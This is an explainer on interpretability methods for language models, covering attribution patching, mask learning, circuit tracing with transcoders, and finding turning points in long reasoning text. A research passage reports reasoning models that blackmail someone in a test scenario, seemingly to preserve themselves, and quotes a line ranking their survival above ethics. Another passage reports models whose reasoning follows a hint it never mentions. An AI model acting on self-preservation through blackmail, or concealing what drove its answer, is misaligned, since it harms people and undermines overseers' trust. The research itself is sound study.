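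The automatic labels for these neurons were less helpful. The label for the top-scoring neuron at "secretaries" described its negative activations as references to objects or concepts. The researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly and found that it responded to plural subjects in English.

For many outputs, nobody knows which word to change to make a good second prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment using only the original sentences to choose the units. In place of the change in activation, they used the activation itself:

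*estimated effect of the neuron = activation × gradient.*

This compares each neuron with zero. Neuron activations again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The results were similar when the researchers tested the circuits by setting the excluded units to zero instead of to their averages.

Researchers can therefore search without a counterfactual prompt, but this version of the experiment still needed an alternative answer because it used the difference between two verbs. Comparing with zero also slightly changes what the scores measure. A neuron that is equally active on "athlete" and "athletes" scores zero in the paired version but can score high in the unpaired one.

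### Learning a mask

Ranking units by their separate effects can be a poor guide to which of them work together. On the benchmark's heads and MLP layers, even exact patching did worse than ten-point integrated gradients. Patching averaged a score of 1.15 when it broke one part at a time, and 0.28 when it restored one part at a time, which is hardly better than a random ranking.

Mask learning changes all the units together. It gives each one a mask value, α, between 0 and 1:

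*value used = α × (value computed normally) + (1 − α) × (value from the changed prompt).*

A unit with an α of 1 works normally, and a unit with an α of 0 gives the output it would have given on the other prompt. The computer runs the model, uses a backward pass to work out which mask values to raise or lower, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The aim is to preserve the preference for "does" with as few units as possible, so older methods add a penalty for every unit that stays on. The penalty's strength needs careful tuning, training can be unstable, and a new mask must be trained for every circuit size.

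Matryoshka attribution, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduced in September 2026, has no penalty. At every training step, it draws a random budget, *k*, and allows the mask values to add up to exactly *k*. Each unit has a score, *s*, and its mask value is

*α = σ(s + c),*

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *c* is the same for every unit and makes the total come out right. Three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2 would get these mask values:

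| Score | α with a budget of 1 | α with a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

After each run, the method adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. A larger budget raises every mask value, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones, and one round of training produces a ranking that works for circuits of any size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that, in the simplest form of the method, the first update is on average a weighted version of integrated gradients. Later updates can correct the first because they measure each unit while the others are partly switched off.

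On heads and MLP layers, Matryoshka attribution averaged 2.06, compared with 1.48 for the better of two older mask methods. Training the older methods repeatedly with different penalties narrowed the gap but took about 50 times as much computation. On connections between parts, Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, scoring 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95.

Perfect faithfulness is 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. Matryoshka attribution trains its scores to make the logit difference as large as possible, which can be done by switching off units that oppose the right answer. Those units also contributed to the model's output. The leaderboard result therefore shows that the method is very good at finding units that support the right answer, but not that its explanations are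 nearly three times as good. Researchers can choose a different training goal, such as matching the full model's logit difference.

The benchmark's score also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Arora, Acharya and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits much more weight and is based on how often a circuit still prefers the right token. On compactness, the standard version of their method averaged 0.83 for connections, below the 0.93 of five-point integrated gradients. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.56, below the 0.60 of ten-point integrated gradients. Drawing small budgets more often put it slightly ahead on neurons but lowered its score on the main measure.

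Some evidence suggests that the rankings reflect real mechanisms. The same two attention heads, in layers 15 and 16, ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months, and earlier research had linked them to arithmetic.

A mask that preserves the answer may still omit redundant causes, because a small budget favours keeping only one of them. Only a completeness test would reveal the others.

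The method also learns its scores from a whole dataset. Researchers could train it on a single pair of prompts, but with millions of scores to adjust and only one answer to reproduce, it could easily select units that together produce "does" in a way the full model doesn't.

### Which method to use

Exact patching is the best choice when there are few enough units to test each one. For the athlete prompt, testing all 6,144 attention-head outputs would take about a minute at 100 runs per second, so there is little reason to accept the errors of an estimate.

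For neurons on one prompt, RelP is a sensible place to start. Ten-point integrated gradients is a useful check on it because it doesn't treat attention as fixed. This matters most when the heads attend to different words in the two prompts, which researchers can see by comparing attention weights between the runs. The evidence that RelP is better for neurons comes mainly from agreement sentences. In later neuron tests by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, the related method AttnLRP was less compact than integrated gradients (0.54 against 0.60).

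Plain attribution patching is good enough for some tasks. On neurons, its compactness was close to that of integrated gradients for agreement sentences (0.62 against 0.68), but well below it for arithmetic (0.34 against 0.52). Arora, Wu and colleagues found that it tied with RelP on connections between heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods differed from perfect faithfulness by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. Integrated gradients and AttnLRP are safer than RelP for whole heads and MLP layers when prompts are too long for exact patching.

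Matryoshka attribution is most useful for finding a set of units that can do a task together, given many prompts of the same kind. Training it on neurons in the benchmark tests took 5,000 backward passes, which takes minutes rather than weeks.

Whichever method ranks the units, researchers should check the top ones with exact patching. At 100 runs per second, testing the top 500 neurons takes five seconds. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen neurons from the rest takes less than two minutes and would show whether the estimates missed many important neurons, though it would probably not find a handful among 459 million. Researchers should also ablate the top neurons together, in case some act as backups for others.

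## Drawing the computation behind one prompt as a graph

Researchers draw an attribution graph to show which neurons acted on which others, since a list of important neurons leaves this out. Each node is a unit at one position, and each arrow, or edge, has a number for how strongly one unit drove another on that prompt. In the athlete sentence, the graph can show whether a neuron at "athlete" reached the output through attention heads alone, or only by driving a second neuron at "like".

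The best-known way to make such a graph is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer research model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in a companion study (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

### Replacing the MLPs

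One neuron's effect on another is hard to express as a single number because it usually passes through other MLP layers, where the result depends on everything else those layers receive. Circuit tracing avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wide network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few features active at once. A transcoder imitates a step of the model's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point.

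Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer 5, for example, takes its input from the residual stream at layer 5 but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

*imitated MLP output at layer 7 = what the layer-1 features add there + … + what the layer-7 features add there.*

The graph is built with a cross-layer transcoder because models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all in layer 1. On one prompt about capitals, it shortened the average path between prompt and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

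The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active at each token. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

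### Making the copy exact for one prompt

A replacement model that often picks a different token from the original is a poor guide to it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back as fixed numbers, called error nodes. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values, much as RelP does.

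The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output scores as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for the given input, because the errors differ for each prompt.

Once these values are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

*edge from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B.*

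The weight of the edge from A to B is the sum over all routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, excluding routes through other features. One backward pass from B gives all the edges leading into B.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "say Austin" feature raises the score of "Austin". With made-up numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 1.5. A "say a capital" feature adds 1.0 and an error node adds 0.5. The total, 3.0, becomes the "say Austin" feature's activation if it is above that feature's threshold. The edges account for the whole activation, but the graph doesn't explain where the error node's 0.5 came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

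### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. In the example, "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the score for "Austin", the influence of "Texas" through "say Austin" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the score's input directly, its total influence is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

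To do this for every path at once, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares in a matrix, A, and calculate

*influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,*

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. The shares ignore whether an edge is positive or negative, so a feature that pushes hard against "Austin" also ranks highly.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The following figures are for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the International Advanced Security Group.

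| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that researchers can examine, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Higher is better. The score is different from the completeness score used for circuits.

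Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers combine similar features by hand into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and capitalisations. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode because only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method worked for every case.

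Feature splitting makes it hard to avoid grouping features. In one set of 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all 12. The simple diagrams in published studies therefore depend on a researcher's judgement about which features belong together.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers still have to check it against the original model. They change a group of features in the original and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, perhaps because the feature captures only part of a mechanism, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

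Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed because, if the attention weights stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights researchers used to draw the edge. Effects further along the path are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues put the most emphasis on changes in the model's actual output.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and compared the effects on other features with the predicted influences. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

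On a single prompt, circuit tracing matches the original model's output scores exactly, and the edges into each feature add up to that feature's input. The original model may compute these numbers by different steps, and long chains of features are the least reliable part of the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

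Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses both intermediate steps and a shortcut to reach the answer. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin", and the shortcut runs parallel to them.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

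The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the model must have used the information about the state to choose the capital. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger interventions.

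Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to hold conversations, using neurons as the graph's nodes. They used RelP to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5%. When calculating edges, they blocked routes through other neurons so that each edge measured only a direct effect.

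The 23 neurons chosen by hand from the 257 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states instead.

One experiment varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in the dataset. On most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

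Both studies found that the model identifies the state as a separate step, and that a partly independent path makes the answer a capital. They used different models and units, so this finding is unlikely to be an artefact of transcoders. The match between the six groups is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier result when they chose their neurons. Some neuron labels were also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responded mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron had the description "words ending in 'un'".

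Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are as good as transcoders for this purpose. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better, but they compared them with neurons selected for their strong activations. Arora and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the same tracing method could use all the neurons. But in their own work, keeping more than 80% of the model's preference for the right verb on the agreement sentences took about 100,000 connections between neurons.

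### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes, but even its graph covers only a small part of the computation. They report that an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in one to two hours, and that tests take more time. In a summary of the research, Anthropic estimated a few hours of work per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

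Error nodes are a common reason that tracing fails. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware in which some of the words were scrambled. Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find what triggered the refusal.

Graphs leave out inactive features, which can be part of the explanation. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names switch them off. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a second prompt, they would have had to search through millions of inactive features.

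In a joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations reviewed replications on smaller open models. The graphs were generally sensible, although some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. The researchers compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general, and may even hide that method. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas graphs of addition show separate features for different combinations of digits.

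### Why a head attends where it does

As with RelP, fixing the attention weights makes the edges easy to calculate but leaves out the reasons for those weights. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

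The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced its answer back to the letter B in the question but left out the step that distinguished 1945 from the other years. For the athlete sentence, such a graph might show a head copying the subject's number from "athlete" to "like", but not why the head attended to "athlete" instead of "managers".

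In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a partial remedy. If the state at each position is a sum of features, the score behind each attention weight is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

*term = strength at the current position × strength at the earlier position × how well the head matches the two.*

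The score also includes terms for constants and reconstruction errors. In the athlete sentence, suppose a feature at "like" has a strength of 2 and means that a main verb comes next. At "athlete", a feature for the subject of the main clause has a strength of 1.5. If the match between them is 1, the pair adds 3 to the score. If "managers" has a feature for the subject of the inner clause, with a strength of 1.5 and a match of −0.5, that pair subtracts 1.5. The head will then attend more to "athlete" than to "managers", unless the other terms outweigh this difference.

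Researchers also need to know which attention heads produced each edge. Information can travel between features in distant layers through many chains of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are about 1.5 × 10^15 chains across ten layers, before counting the positions they pass through. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and its attention part can be divided among that layer's heads. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the edges may apply only to the prompt being traced.

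In the Aunt Sally example, this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads copied the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where they affected attention scores, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads to get that result. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

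For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. This explains how the model found B, but error nodes hid much of how it had identified 1945 as correct.

In another example, Haiku was asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and said "Yes". Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one only in the inputs to these heads' attention scores, the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

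These explanations are still incomplete. A head's attention to one word depends on how all the other words score, and researchers have to look for the important competing words by hand. The method also doesn't fully account for word order, which would matter in a text that mentions several aunts.

### Can the graph leave out a step?

A transcoder can give the right outputs by a different method from the model's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows this with a small network that calculates absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it that the network didn't have. The feature disappeared when the transcoder was penalised for responding differently from the network to small changes in the input. Olah also argues that having to match the output of every layer limits how far a transcoder's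 method can differ from the model's.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that this protection can fail when features contribute to several layers. Suppose the real calculation goes from A to B to C. A feature that detects A can supply both B and C directly. The outputs of both layers then match, but the graph shows two one-step paths and omits C's dependence on B.

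The researchers built a two-layer network to demonstrate this. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and must determine whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons:

*e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1).*

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same is true of *g* and *h* for the other pair. The second layer combines the results:

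*answer = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1).*

The answer is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four first-layer features detected the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and supplied both the comparisons and the answer. A graph made from this transcoder would wrongly suggest that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

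The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it is lower for one early feature that contributes to many layers than for a separate feature in each layer. Each active feature adds to the penalty according to the length of a single vector containing its outputs to all layers. If a feature makes contributions of length 1 to nine layers, that vector has length √9 = 3, not 9.

Some evidence from real language models supports this. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, but with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

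The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations for the same output. Gemma 2 2B has memorised a common software licence in which the word "sell" ends a list of verbs. Separate transcoders revealed general features for present-tense verbs working with features for "sell". Suppressing the verb features changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and made the answer look like pure memorisation.

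The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the separate transcoders could be the ones that are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had already cited the Copenhagen prompt as a possible case of unfaithfulness, because the cross-layer graph hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. But when they changed activations and compared the effects with those in the original model, the two kinds of transcoder did about equally well, although errors grew slightly faster over many layers with separate transcoders.

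An explanation of one output should identify the steps the model used. The toy transcoder's graph gets those steps wrong, even though the transcoder gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. Another objection is that a different internal method matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so a stronger demonstration would find other inputs on which the transcoder fails. This is a reasonable standard for predicting behaviour, but it is too lenient for explaining one output, because a transcoder could meet it while using different steps from the model.

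One proposed fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it contributes to. A researcher who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let features contribute only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts.

Cross-layer transcoders don't always skip steps. The Dallas graph included Texas, and replacing it with California confirmed that this step affected the answer. A missing step is harder to interpret. If a cross-layer graph showed "athlete" leading straight to "does", a researcher should redraw it with separate transcoders or neurons before concluding that no step came between them.

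## Finding when a computation happens in long prompts and generated text

An attribution graph explains one token, but reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. Researchers have to find where in that text the model settled on its answer before they can patch that point or graph it.

### Depth and generation order

A language model computes through its layers within each run, and along the text as it adds tokens from run to run. Identifying when it worked something out therefore requires both a layer and a position in the text.

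Attention lets later positions use earlier results, but only from lower layers. When Llama writes its 300th token, a head in layer 20 can fetch anything that layers 1 to 19 computed at position 50, but not what layer 25 computed there. If the model works something out in layer 31, only the heads in layer 32 can read it at later positions. To make it available to all the other layers, the model has to write it as a token, which is then processed from layer 1. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a standard transformer can reason for more steps than it has layers only by writing tokens.

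A result can also stay at one position for some time before it affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They added a pattern representing "lightning" to the states at the positions of the question. The model didn't write "lightning" until its answer reached the point of saying what the thought was. It also reported other planted concepts in most trials. To explain why the model wrote "lightning", a researcher would have to follow attention back to the question.

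### Narrowing the search

Each position can attend to itself and to every earlier one, so a text of *T* tokens gives each attention head *T*(*T* + 1)/2 pairs of positions.

| Tokens in the text | Pairs for one head | Pairs for all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 512 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 51 billion |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5.1 trillion |

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) reports that storing a single head's attention weights for 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes. Storing them for all of Llama's heads takes about 20 terabytes.

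Researchers can avoid most of this work by going from coarse to fine:

1. **Find the sentence.** Replace or hide one sentence at a time and measure how the answer changes.
2. **Find the token.** Score the tokens in the sentences that matter, and look for the one at which the text took a new direction.
3. **Find the layer and unit.** Patch each layer at those few positions, rank the heads and neurons there with gradients, and check the top ones by exact patching.

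In one study of written reasoning, the average text had 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences, and the model had 48 layers. Patching every layer at every position would take about 202,000 runs to explain one token. Restricting the search to one sentence of about 29 tokens cuts this to about 1,400. The sequence of three steps is a reasonable plan, but it has not been tested, because the steps come from separate lines of research.

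### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect piece of its reasoning for each.

To test a sentence, they cut the text just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the continuations differ. They kept those that began with a sentence of a different meaning, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

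*importance of a sentence = divergence between the answers without it and the answers with it.*

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed over final answers instead of next tokens. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating roughly 30 million tokens for one piece of reasoning with 144 sentences. This assumes 100 new continuations per sentence, each about half as long as the original on average.

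In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked towards 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. As the model kept working towards 20 in sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell steadily. The share rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The model therefore turned towards the right answer in sentence 13, although the number 19 first appeared much later, after the conversion.

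An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It missed sentence 13 because the model had announced the calculation but not yet done it. The older test gave the most weight to sentences that carry out calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or express doubt. Once the model has chosen a plan, many of the calculations follow from it.

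### A sentence's effect and the effect of what follows

Resampling sentence 13 also replaces every sentence after it. If the answer changes, the model may have read sentence 13 while writing the answer, or it may have read only the result of a calculation that sentence 13 led to. Resampling measures both effects together, so it is useful for finding a turning point but not for tracing the attention heads that produced the final token.

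To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text the same and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary problem, sentence 12, where the model wrote that it would recheck its answer of 20, directly affected sentence 43, where it wrote that 19 and 20 did not match, and sentence 66, where it explained the mistake.

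Blocking attention also has a drawback, because the model wasn't trained with sentences hidden in this way. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect effects have less room to build up. Some disagreement is expected because the measures capture different things, but correlations this low are weak evidence that either measure is right about a particular pair of sentences.

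Attention weights offer a quicker clue to which sentences matter. Some attention heads, mostly in later layers, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. Different receiver heads tended to attend to the same sentences, usually ones containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work. Ablating these heads reduced the model's accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But the attention a sentence received had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, so receiver heads are more useful for choosing which sentences to test than for determining their effects.

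### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is removed, a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Resampling then suggests that the sentence didn't matter, just as ablating one of two redundant heads suggests that the head didn't matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text. The number of attempts needed shows how persistent the idea is, and the answers in the runs without it show its effect.

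They applied this to a test scenario in which four reasoning models blackmail someone, seemingly to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Ordinary resampling had shown about the same effect for all kinds of sentence. The runs in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways too, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of removing that idea.

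Researchers can also insert a sentence of their own, but the model may ignore it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had no effect on the text around them 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model had produced at that point. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision far more. Researchers who use only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that the written reasoning has little influence.

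Sometimes a model's reasoning has no single turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish, so the hint could affect the answer only through the copied sentences. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. One small effect of the hint was that the reasoning contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

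Gradual influence is hard to detect one sentence at a time. With 100 continuations, the estimated frequency of an answer that occurs half the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a sentence that shifts that frequency by two points would look irrelevant. When no sentence stands out, copying progressively longer stretches of text, as in the hint experiment, is a better test.

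### Scoring single tokens

Resampling from every token would take about 29 times as many continuations as resampling from every sentence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, instead score tokens from the residual stream. Their method, MIST, combines two quantities:

*necessity = log-probability of the answer − its log-probability with the token's states set to zero,*

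*sufficiency = log-probability of the answer with the token's state added to a run without the reasoning − its log-probability in that run alone.*

The sufficiency test runs the model on the question alone and replaces the state at the final position with the token's state. This resembles denoising, while the necessity test resembles noising. Measuring necessity and sufficiency exactly takes at least one run per token, so MIST uses gradients to estimate both at each layer, with two backward passes for the whole text. It then combines the estimates across layers, giving more weight to layers that make the answer more likely.

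On 100 pieces of mathematical reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rankings of tokens had a correlation of −0.07. A token that the answer depends on therefore usually doesn't supply the answer by itself, and a researcher would get very different lists from the two scores.

Zhao and colleagues designed MIST to shorten reasoning. They kept the top-scoring tokens and trained models to write in the shortened style. On two sets of maths problems, these models were more accurate than ones trained with the strongest rival method. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful tokens, but weaker evidence about what caused one answer. MIST also shares the weaknesses of attribution patching and zero ablation. It scores tokens by their effect on the correct answer, so to explain a mistake, a researcher would have to score them by their effect on the answer the model gave.

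### Thinning attention in long texts

Stream, the method of Rosser and colleagues, finds the important attention links without computing every pair. It works on blocks of tokens, for example 32 at a time, which is roughly a sentence. For each block, it does the following in every head:

1. Divide the earlier text into *k* stretches and estimate how well each matches the current block.
2. Split the stretches in half, keep the best-matching ones and discard the rest.
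3. Repeat until *k* single blocks remain, and cut the attention links to all the others.

The researchers then look for the smallest *k* at which the model still produces the same next two tokens. The time needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and the memory grows in proportion to it.

Rosser and colleagues found that Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. It removed 90% to 96% in a one-billion-parameter model tested on finding a fact hidden in a long irrelevant text.

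They used one such text, of 1,000 tokens with the fact near the middle, to trace how the fact reached the output. The model found the fact when each block kept links to six others, but not when each kept only three. They removed the links that both versions shared, leaving the ones that made the difference. The fact appeared to reach the output by two routes, one through a pair of intermediate blocks and one through the last few blocks before the answer.

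This is a quick way to decide which positions to patch, but the remaining links aren't a full explanation. Stream keeps the links that match most strongly, so it may drop a weak one that matters. It also ignores the MLPs, and checking that two tokens stay unchanged is a weak test for a long answer. When the researchers held the amount of pruning constant, the small model began to miss facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, because blocks there have more earlier text to choose from. These results also don't show how well the method works on much larger models.

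### The Jacobian lens

These methods show where to look but not what the model was computing there. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. For any layer and position, it lists the words that the state there tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an intermediate state, as if no layers were left. This works well near the end of the model but poorly earlier, where the model represents information differently. The J-lens first translates the state into the form used by the last layer. For each layer *ℓ*, the translation is a matrix:

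*J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).*

Here *h(ℓ, t)* is the state at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *h(final, t′)* is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the final state changes as each number in the earlier state starts to change. For Llama 3.1 8B, it would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions in them. The readout is then

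*word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)),*

where *norm* is the model's usual rescaling, *W* converts a final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

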